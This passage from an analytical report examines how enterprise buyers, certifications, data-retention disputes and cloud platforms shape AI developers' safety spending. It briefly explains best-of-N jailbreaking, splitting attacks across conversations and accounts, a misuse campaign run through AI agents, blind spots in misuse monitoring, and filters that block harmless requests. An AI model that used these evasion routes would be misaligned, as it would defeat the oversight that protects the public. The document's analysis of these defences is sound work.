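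Business customers also worry about copyright, and a developer can offer them an indemnity, which is a promise to pay their legal costs and damages if someone sues over what the model wrote. Copyright claims can be expensive. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A developer that offers an indemnity needs lawyers, records of its training data, and filters that stop the model from reproducing protected text. The filters and records are arguably compliance work, but the legal bills are an ordinary business cost.

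The contract may also set service levels, such as the share of the year the API must work. A 99.9% promise allows almost nine hours of failure a year, while 99.999% allows about five minutes. To meet these promises, the developer needs spare computers and engineers on call. Buyers call this reliability, but it belongs in none of the four categories of safety spending, because an API can run without interruption and still give wrong answers.

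A customer such as a hospital can ask for better terms when its contract comes up for renewal. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) advises companies to demand explicit safety obligations from suppliers that use Anthropic's strongest models, and to require security software vendors to disclose which models and guardrails they use. This is an analyst firm's advice, so it may not describe what most buyers do.

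Few buyers leave a supplier. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm, found that 11% of the buyers it surveyed had switched AI suppliers in the past year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. But buyers can spend less with a supplier without leaving it. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found that 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three developers' model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A hospital that dislikes an update could send half of its notes to a competitor the following week, though it might have to rewrite its instructions for the competitor's model.

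| Step | What the developer must build or staff | Category of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Activity logs, access controls, staff to answer questions | Security and compliance, some trust and safety |
| Audit reports | Written procedures, compliance staff, outside auditors | Security and compliance |
| Data and health contracts | Deletion systems, barriers between customer data and training, privacy lawyers | Security and compliance |
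| Buyer's own tests | Training and testing on the customer's kind of task | Reliability work, mixed with making the model more capable |
| Copyright indemnity | Output filters, training-data records, lawyers | Partly security and compliance, mostly legal costs |
| Service levels | Spare computers, engineers on call | None |
| Renewal | Account managers, notice of model changes, updated audits | Mostly security and compliance |

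Much of the compliance work costs about the same for a thousand customers as for ten thousand, because the developer can show them all the same audit report. A compliance department that costs $30 million a year (an invented figure) would take 3% of revenue at a developer with $1 billion in sales and 0.1% at one with $30 billion. Business customers can therefore get a developer to do this work without making its safety spending grow as fast as its sales.

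### How buyers rank security, price and performance

Venture-capital firms that own shares in AI developers ran the best-known surveys of business buyers. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between June 30 and July 10, 2025. All were building AI applications, and they worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees or start-ups that had raised at least $5 million.

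Menlo Ventures concluded that performance drives buyers' decisions. The percentages for buyers' reasons in *Changing of the guard*, by the German technology site Heise, differ sharply from those in Menlo Ventures' late 2024 report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2024).

| Reason for moving to another model or supplier | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 42% | 61% |
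| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Security | 46% ("security and safety") | 22% ("security and compliance") |

Interest in security may not have halved, because the two reports asked different questions. The 2024 answer option combined security with safety, and the 2025 option combined it with compliance. The 2024 figures were about moving to a new model, while Heise describes the 2025 figures as reasons for changing suppliers. If only the 11% who had changed suppliers answered the 2025 question, about 16 people did, and about four of them (22%) named security.

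Even a larger survey could underestimate how much security matters. A hospital's security staff may already have rejected any supplier without a SOC 2 report by the time its engineers compare models. The engineers would truthfully say they chose on performance, since every remaining supplier had met the security requirement. This kind of screening gives a developer a strong reason to meet the minimum standard but much less reason to exceed it.

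Another survey from 2025 shows more concern about security. Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's computer systems, across 15 industries and interviewed more than two dozen buyers. They reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability as reasons for choosing a model. One buyer told them that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". The two surveys may differ because chief information officers are held responsible for data leaks, while the engineers in the other survey are held responsible for whether a product works.

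In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published answers from a non-random sample of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. About 65% preferred to buy AI from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, easy integration with their existing systems and simpler purchasing. Trust might include safety, but it could equally mean confidence that the supplier will stay in business.

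Both investors' surveys favored companies they had invested in. Menlo Ventures found Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, with 32% of business use against 25%. Wang and colleagues found that 78% of companies were using OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% were using Anthropic's. Both could be right, because Menlo Ventures measured shares of AI work and included start-ups, while Wang and colleagues counted large companies that used each developer at all. Neither survey shows much about how highly buyers would rank safety if it were listed separately from security.

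### Does safety win contracts?

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, provides the most direct example. Nick Johnston, who runs its technology partnerships, told Kahn that customers had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. The pressure came especially from customers in finance and health care, where a leak or a wrong answer can lead to regulatory action or lawsuits. This fits the theory, but Johnston was describing other companies' reasons, and by "secure" he may have meant something narrower than safety.

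Most of the other customers in Kahn's article gave different reasons. The design-software company Figma chose Claude for one product because it was good at writing code, and kept using OpenAI and Google models for others. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, put Claude into part of its office software after finding it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical-trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it performed better at the tasks they cared about.

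Kahn reported that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, which is good evidence that they pay for reliability. But none of these buyers described paying more for a model that was less likely to help a terrorist.

Anthropic's sales staff treat reliability as part of safety. Kate Jensen, who runs the company's business in the Americas, said customers ask, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A competitor can also meet that demand by building a better model, without doing any safety research.

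Regulators could give buyers a stronger reason to ask about safety. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has urged the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, to encourage checks on banks' riskier uses of AI. A bank would have to document its conclusion that a system was safe enough to use, with help from outside assessors if it lacked the expertise. AIUC sells such assessments and would profit from the change, but banks that had to write these reports would probably demand more evidence from developers.

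### A certificate with an insurer behind it

AIUC also sells insurance, and it created the AIUC-1 certificate that Cursor added. The January 2026 version of the standard has 49 controls, which LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists in six groups. Most of the controls fit fairly easily into the categories of safety spending.

| Group in AIUC-1 | Controls | Example | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
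| Accountability | 15 | A written plan for responding to harmful outputs | Security and compliance |
| Safety | 12 | Outside tests for harmful outputs at least every three months | Trust and safety |
| Security | 9 | Detecting attempts to manipulate an agent with planted text | Security and compliance |
| Data and privacy | 7 | Keeping one customer's data from reaching another | Security and compliance |
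| Reliability | 4 | Outside tests of whether an agent takes unauthorized actions | Reliability work |
| Society | 2 | Guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Catastrophic-risk research |

A certifier paid by the companies it certifies has a reason to be lenient. Zeltser, who reviewed AIUC-1, compares the arrangement with the inflated credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would bear the losses if an agent they had certified caused harm. Regular outside tests could help meet Shavell's condition for useful insurance, which was that the insurer could see how careful the firm was.

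But an insurer's losses are capped too, by its policy limits. If AIUC insured an agent for up to $50 million, a $5 trillion disaster would cost it no more than a $50 million accident. Insurance may therefore strengthen buyers' existing demands without adding many new ones.

The certificate also covers an agent, which often comes from a software company that buys its model from someone else. AIUC-1 requires that company to investigate its model supplier's data handling, security and regulatory compliance. LatticeFlow's description of this requirement does not include the supplier's research on catastrophic risk.

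### Are controllable models enough?

Amodei has argued for years that businesses want much of what safety researchers want. He told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were companies that cared a lot about a model not doing anything unpredictable or making up facts. In 2025, he told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models for businesses, which "value trust and reliability". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarizes the argument: companies want models that people can easily control and understand, and avoiding disaster requires such models too.

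Some of Anthropic's work serves both business customers' needs and broader safety goals. The company uses separate AI models, called constitutional classifiers, to detect attempts to get around Claude's rules and to check its answers. Kahn reported that many customers thought these and other measures made it harder to push Claude into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A bank might pay for the system to protect its secrets and get the protection against bioweapons as well. Interpretability could work similarly if a method for explaining why a model refused a loan also helped researchers detect deception.

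Buyers' own documents are one test of how far this overlap goes. The *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) from the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organization, has 53 numbered items. Thirteen are about privacy and copyright, eleven about training data and eight about bias. None is about catastrophic risk. The closest four cover tests by people who try to make the system misbehave, safety evaluations on request and content filters, but a supplier could answer them in full without mentioning pathogens or a model that evades its operators.

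The ACLU asks about more than its own liability, including the working conditions of people who label training data and steps to limit the harm that data centers do to Indigenous communities. The missing questions are therefore more likely to reflect what buyers currently think of as AI risk than indifference to harm to others. The ACLU also uses this questionnaire alongside its general security review, and a bank or defense contractor might ask very different questions.

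AIUC-1 does better, with two of its 49 controls on catastrophic or large-scale misuse: one for cyberattacks and one for weapons that could cause mass casualties. The requirement may be weak, since CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* words it as "implement or document" guardrails, though LatticeFlow's version calls for both. Zeltser also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some controls in this group and the safety group, and advises buyers to check what testing took place.

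Of the 102 items in these two documents, two concern catastrophic risk, though this is a tiny sample. A few of AIUC-1's other controls are also relevant, such as those that stop an agent from exceeding its permissions. Counting controls can't show whether work on such controls helps alignment research.

Buyers have an understandable reason not to ask developers to prevent misuse by other people. If a hospital refuses to buy a model because criminals could use it to design a virus, the criminals can still use it, so the hospital gives up a useful tool and barely reduces the risk. Only a government or a large group of buyers acting together could expect its refusal to change what developers do.

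The word "controllable" is also ambiguous between reliability and preventing misuse. A company wants a model that follows its instructions, but if the customer is malicious, a perfectly obedient model is more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses. Preventing misuse requires the developer to limit what customers can do, which reliability work alone doesn't accomplish.

The argument is also weak for rare failures. If a model badly misreads one note in every 10,000, the hospital has only about a 5% chance of seeing the mistake in its test of 500 notes. It would discover the problem after it started using the model, complain, and probably get a fix. That process isn't reliable when a failure is irreversible, or when a model behaves well only while people are checking it.

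Amodei doesn't claim that the two goals always align. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that he admitted the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. Part of his argument to Kahn was that business customers give a developer better incentives than advertising does, because advertising rewards products that hold people's attention. That claim could be true even if businesses never pay for research on catastrophic risk.

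Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how safety measures that protect the public can differ from those business customers want. The company sent some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model instead, which it said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It set the filter cautiously, so it also caught some harmless requests. Forrester noted that Anthropic also began keeping all customers' prompts and answers for 30 days to detect abuse, even when contracts promised zero retention. These measures might give a drug company doing legitimate research worse answers and less privacy, while mostly benefiting people who don't use Fable.

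## What happens when customers want fewer safeguards?

Some safeguards that protect the public also hinder business customers. When customers complain, a developer can keep the safeguard and lose sales, drop it, or pay for a version they will accept. Anthropic did all three in 2026, in disputes over stored prompts, military use and blocked requests.

### Why Anthropic began storing prompts

Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of business customers' prompts and answers when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The rule also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only approved partners can use. Customers with zero data retention, many of them in regulated industries such as banking and health care, could keep those terms only for older models. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, customers who want the newer models must turn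 on storage in a separate part of their account and accept extra terms. Until they do, their requests to those models return an error.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each version has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the guardrails, 500 attempts have about a 92% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request alone and then discards it can't detect the repetition. Software that compares stored requests could detect it and block the account after a few dozen attempts.

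Attackers can also split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example that OpenAI gave to Axios, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A company's own IT staff might ask any of these questions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic described a real operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions.

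Stolen credentials are a particular problem for business customers. A thief using a bank's key looks like the bank, so the developer can detect the theft only if the thief's behavior differs from the bank's usual behavior. That requires some record of what the bank usually does.

Anthropic's staff had no access to the stored text by default. When automated systems flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

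### The customers' objections

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, and that banks, health-care providers and law firms found they couldn't adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

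Letting another supplier store sensitive data is a lot of work for a regulated company. Companies told Anthropic that they have to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Only certain people may see some of the text, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. A law firm might trust Anthropic's reviewers to be careful and still be unable to let them read a client's file.

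According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the companies generally understood why storing data helped to catch misuse. Anthropic had an interest in describing the complaints this way, but its account is plausible because large companies already monitor their own employees for theft and fraud, and many now want help monitoring AI agents.

In a report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic conceded that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also described the policy as a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, which is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described.

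OpenAI, the main competitor, did not follow. On August 19, it promised that eligible API customers could still have zero data retention on its most capable models. Its post, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), also previewed Private Safety Processing, its own method of detecting misuse. OpenAI told reporters that it needed some context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Under OpenAI's method, however, the customer would control the stored text.

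Customers' complaints, and perhaps the expectation that a competitor would exploit them, probably did more than OpenAI's offer to change Anthropic's course. Bloomberg reported a day after OpenAI's post that Anthropic was already developing a similar system, so the work must have begun before the post. OpenAI may still have influenced the timing of the announcement.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks, and had consulted a quarter of the 100 largest US companies by revenue. Losing these customers would hurt Anthropic most, and their needs may differ from those of a ten-person clinic.

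### What the replacements store, and where

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer sets up storage for prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic deletes its temporary copies. Its software scans the stored text for signs of misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Metz reports that the scans are occasional and last 15 minutes.

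When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the case contains the type of harm, its status and the IDs of the flagged conversations. The customer's security staff investigate and report back. Anthropic also receives an alert, but not the text.

Private Safety Processing works in much the same way, except that customers can keep the text on their own systems or on OpenAI's. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert and can restrict the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI made a mistake can share the conversation to appeal.

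| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider for some cloud customers, for 30 days | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, for 30 days | Alerts and data about them, but no text |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | On systems the customer controls | Category and severity of alerts |
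| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | On OpenAI's systems, under the customer's encryption keys | Category and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic's temporary zero retention | Nowhere after processing | No stored conversations |

Both replacements give customers more privacy, but they may be worse at stopping misuse in some cases. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the evidence and the supplier to hold the alert. Anthropic has now moved to OpenAI's position. If the customer is the attacker, perhaps a front company, the evidence goes to the people Anthropic is trying to catch. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't read the conversation to check whether the alert is right.

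According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company can end zero retention for a specific customer, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the conversations its software flags. This policy resembles Anthropic's June rule, but applies only to customers who have given OpenAI reason for concern.

Separate storage also makes it harder to connect evidence from different customers. An attacker who splits a job between stolen accounts at three companies leaves part of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic would have to connect the parts using only alerts and account data, and there may be no alert if each part looks harmless.

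The customer also takes on some of the labor, because a regulated firm now has to staff its own queue of alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Suppose a bank's agents run 20,000 sessions a day, the software flags one in a thousand, and each case takes half an hour to check. That is ten hours of work a day, more than one full-time analyst can do. The checking may also be awkward. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff can't read the stored safety records directly, so they presumably have to find the conversation in their own logs. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage, which Anthropic expects to cost little.

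Even if a company promises that its employees can't see a conversation, any software that scans the conversation has to decrypt it first. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

### Twelve weeks without the safeguard

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards before it was ready. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention and no replacement for the missing monitoring.

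Some protections remained. Anthropic's usage policy still applied, and its filters still checked each request as it arrived. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the offer covers only customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it if someone misuses it. The offer includes the Fable models but not Mythos, which has fewer guardrails, so Anthropic gave up the monitoring on the version that had other protections. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule stayed in place for non-enterprise subscribers, so the change did not help an attacker who signed up for an ordinary account.

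Anthropic lost the ability to compare the exempted customers' requests over time. A criminal who stole a hospital's key could send 500 versions of a forbidden request, and Anthropic would have no stored text to search for them. Eligible customers are probably less likely than average to misuse a model deliberately, but their credentials are more valuable to steal. Anthropic wrote in its September announcement that it had already seen thieves use enterprise customers' credentials, and that such misuse was hard to detect without monitoring. The company therefore accepted, for twelve weeks, a risk it had in June called serious enough to override contracts.

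The public beta opened to eligible customers on November 23. It worked for those who bought Claude directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, but not yet through Microsoft's. On November 24, Anthropic was still offering the temporary exemption and had extended it to Fable 5.2, a model it had released that month. Going into December, some customers had the new monitoring, some had agreed to 30-day storage with Anthropic, and others had neither.

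OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. By late November its documentation listed the system as an option for customers with zero retention and referred them to a setup guide and a technical paper. According to Metz, OpenAI was also running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts from the company even while its models were processing them. Customers might soon expect that level of privacy, and the developer would then have to build its misuse checks into the sealed system or give them up.

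Neither company has shown how much misuse its system catches, so it is hard to tell whether Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is a better safeguard than the June rule or just easier to sell. It does protect more traffic than a strict rule that drives customers to a competitor with weaker monitoring.

### The Pentagon dispute

The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that marks a supplier as a danger to national security.

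There are reasonable arguments for the government's position. Congress and the courts already decide what the military may do, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A commander might also hesitate to rely on a tool whose maker could object to a mission. But a law written before these systems existed may permit things that the legislators who passed it would have banned. For example, software that can read millions of messages removes the labor costs that used to limit surveillance. A company is also normally free to decide what it sells. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build high-tech surveillance states, and said it was committed to working with free societies to prevent this.

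Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August, a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus in October, it had asked the full court to rehear the case.

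In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that the case, however it ends, could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protections. A bank that has no interest in autonomous weapons might still avoid a supplier that the government calls a security risk. One customer's objection to a safeguard can therefore reduce sales to many others, particularly if that customer is the government.

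Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so growth elsewhere more than made up for whatever the dispute cost. That revenue came from many large buyers. A developer with five equally large customers would have found it much harder to refuse one of them.

Anthropic's refusal may have done little to prevent the uses the company objected to. If a competitor accepts the government's terms, the military gets a similar model and Anthropic loses the sale. Whether the refusal still matters depends on people outside the company. It does if Anthropic's model is much better for the job, if other developers adopt the same limits, or if the dispute leads Congress to write those limits into law.

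### Blocked requests and vetted customers

Customers also complain when guardrails block legitimate work. Computer security is especially difficult because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. A bank's engineer asking Claude to find weaknesses in the bank's payment software sends much the same request as a thief who has stolen a copy of the software.

Anthropic acknowledged such complaints when it released Fable 5.1, saying it was responding to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. It said its newest cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests.

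That improvement has two sources, which Anthropic did not separate. The filters may have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which benefits everyone except attackers. But Anthropic also changed the rules to let users search for software vulnerabilities, while still forbidding them to develop exploits, the code that uses a vulnerability to break in. This change helps both the bank's engineer and the thief. A developer can always reduce mistaken blocks by blocking less, so the 60% figure means little without a figure for how many harmful requests get through.

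The new rule will still frustrate some defenders, because security teams sometimes write an exploit to prove that a weakness is real or to persuade a manager to pay for the repair.

Developers can also give vetted customers a less restricted model. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* describes Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026 and used an early version of Mythos for defensive security work. FIS, which runs payment and banking systems, uses the project to test Anthropic's strongest models against its own systems. Anthropic also worked with the US government to develop a program that gives access to the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. At the time, it was fighting another part of the government in court.

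Vetting avoids some of the tradeoff between blocking too much and too little, because the developer doesn't have to guess a user's intentions from a single request. But it takes staff time, and it probably favors large organizations that can prove who they are over independent researchers who look for bugs. It also fails if someone steals a vetted customer's credentials. This may be why Anthropic kept the storage rule for Mythos when it relaxed the rule for Fable.

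### When pressure produces a better safeguard

Revenue alone would not have led Anthropic to build Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Suppose the June rule drove away customers worth $500 million a year in profit, and a replacement that satisfied them cost $50 million a year to build and run (both figures are invented). Dropping the rule would recover all $500 million, while replacing it would net $450 million. A developer that sees no other benefit in monitoring would therefore drop it.

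The replacement makes sense only if the monitoring is worth at least $50 million a year to the developer for some other reason. Customers may want the new system because it looks for stolen credentials and for agents breaking into their databases, both of which harm them directly. The developer may also fear the losses from a disaster, or its leaders may care about preventing one regardless of profit. Anthropic probably had all of these reasons, so the case can't show which was decisive.

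As with Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, customers who want protection for themselves can end up supporting protection for the public. The same scans check for a bank's stolen credentials and for attempts to develop biological weapons, and the bank has no reason to object once the text stays in its own storage.

Compromise works when customers dislike a side effect of a safeguard, such as the storage of confidential text or the blocking of harmless questions, because engineers can often reduce the side effect and keep most of the protection. It doesn't work when the customer wants to do what the safeguard prevents. For example, no encryption method would have settled the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, so one of them had to give way.

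Anthropic could have kept the June rule until the replacement was ready and lost some sales for another twelve weeks. It was also preparing for its share offering, when losing large customers would have been especially unwelcome. A developer can avoid this choice by designing the privacy protections before it launches a model, but then it has to spend the money before any customer has complained.

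A legal requirement removes much of the pressure from customers to drop a safeguard. If OpenAI's software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for staff to review, even when the customer has zero data retention. US law requires developers to report such material, so a customer can't avoid the check by switching to another American developer, and OpenAI doesn't lose sales by doing it.

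## Who does the safety work when models are sold through cloud platforms?

Cloud platforms grew from a minor source of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to nearly half of it by 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* explains that they keep a fee from each sale. The revenue totals and cloud shares below come from Financial Express, and the last column is their product.

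| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Cloud sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | About $2.2 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

The platforms' fees reduce what Anthropic can spend. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimated that the fees came to about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that had gone to the three cloud companies, they would have collected about 35 cents per dollar, but other partners received some of it, so the true figure is lower. Even at 16 cents, a customer might reasonably expect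 the platform to do some of the safety work.

### From the developer to the end user

Suppose an airline uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock to build a chatbot that answers travelers' questions. Anthropic trains the model and decides which requests it should refuse. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs the model, bills the airline and offers extra filters. The airline writes the chatbot's instructions and chooses the filters. The traveler sees the airline's logo and probably doesn't know that Anthropic or AWS is involved.

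The airline can record every conversation. AWS's computers process all the text, and its filters check whatever the airline selects. Anthropic has the least direct view, though it still scans conversations that people have with its strongest models for misuse. Business customers can now keep the text of those conversations in their own cloud accounts, The Stack reports. Anthropic also controls access to Mythos 5 on Bedrock, which companies must request from its account team, according to AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*.

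A traveler who gets an abusive answer from an airline's Claude-based chatbot will probably complain to the airline. The airline can change its instructions or filters the same day, but it can't retrain Claude, so it would have to pass a problem with the model itself to AWS or Anthropic. Each company may think another one should fix it. Someone who loses money to a scam written with Claude is worse off, because they usually can't tell which model wrote the message or which platform supplied it, and so don't know where to report it.

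The law has not settled who should pay for harm from AI systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the companies that develop these systems or the customers that buy them should be accountable. Contracts can settle part of the question. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to cover some copyright claims against its customers. In some cases, customers keep this protection only if they leave certain filters on. This gives them a reason to do so, and Microsoft can enforce the condition because it runs the filters itself and can check that they are on.

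The platform has a weaker reason than the developer to worry about any one model. If a bad answer makes the airline switch from Claude to another model on Bedrock, Anthropic loses the customer and AWS keeps it, though Amazon would still lose a little as an Anthropic shareholder. The airline can also switch without a new contract, so Anthropic may lose more sales over an unpopular safeguard on a cloud platform than it does among direct customers.

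### Amazon's optional filters and Microsoft's defaults

AWS calls its filters Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when a traveler sends a question to an airline's chatbot. The filters check the question first. If one blocks it, the question never reaches the model, and the traveler gets a message the airline wrote in advance. Otherwise the model answers, and the filters check the answer and can pass it, block it, or edit it to hide personal data.

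AWS charges by the "text unit", a block of up to 1,000 characters. These were its standard prices in August 2026:

| Filter | What it does | Price per 1,000 text units |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Block harmful text and attempts to manipulate the model | $0.15 |
| Denied topics | Block subjects that the customer rules out | $0.15 |
| Sensitive information filters | Find personal data and block or hide it | $0.10, or free for simple pattern matching |
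| Word filters | Block words on a list | Free |
| Contextual grounding checks | Test whether an answer is relevant and agrees with its source | $0.10 |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Test an answer against a set of rules, such as medical guidelines | $0.17 for each set of rules |

All of these are optional, and the airline pays only for the ones it turns on. If it turns on none, the traveler still has the protections Anthropic trained into the model.

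Microsoft turns many filters on by default for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, its cloud platform. As of July 2025, Microsoft checked questions and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Its software grades text in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the default threshold is medium. By default, Azure also looks for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) in questions and for copyrighted text or code in answers. Microsoft offers further checks through Azure AI Content Safety. The September 2026 documentation of MuleSoft, whose software connects to that service, lists tests for instructions hidden in documents and for answers that their sources don't support.

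Azure customers can make the content filters stricter or looser, but in late 2024 they needed Microsoft's approval to turn them partly or fully off, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Default filters like these probably protect more users than optional ones, since busy engineers often leave the settings alone.

Customers can also run into errors caused by default filters they didn't choose. Rehman (2025), an Azure customer, complained that his company's bots couldn't process valid customer information and that some emails and text messages went out with details missing. A moderator on Microsoft's help forum blamed the default filters, which sometimes block legitimate text.

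Azure's four harm categories don't include biological weapons or cyberattacks. Protection against those depends mainly on what OpenAI has built into the model and on any separate monitoring by Microsoft or OpenAI.

### What it costs to filter a chatbot

AWS gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that answers 1,000 questions an hour. The average question has 200 characters, which count as one text unit, and the average answer has 1,500, which count as two. Content filters and denied topics together cost $0.30 per 1,000 units, so the chatbot's 3,000 units cost $0.90 an hour.

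At roughly four characters per token, the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 375,000 in that hour. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens on Bedrock, so the model costs $0.15 plus $5.63, or about $5.78. The filters add about 16% to that cost. The same calculation for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gives very different percentages.

| Model | Model cost per hour | Filter cost per hour | Filters as a share of model cost |
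|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $12.65 | $0.90 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.78 | $0.90 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $5.06 | $0.90 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.51 | $0.90 | 178% |

A company that picks Luna to save money would nearly triple its bill by adding the two filters. Checking only the questions would cut the filter cost to $0.30 an hour but miss harmful answers to innocent questions.

Real chatbots usually send the model more than the traveler's question. If the airline adds 2,000 tokens of instructions and refund rules to each question, the Sonnet bill rises to about $11.78 an hour. The filters then cost 8% of that bill if they skip the added text and 28% if they check it.

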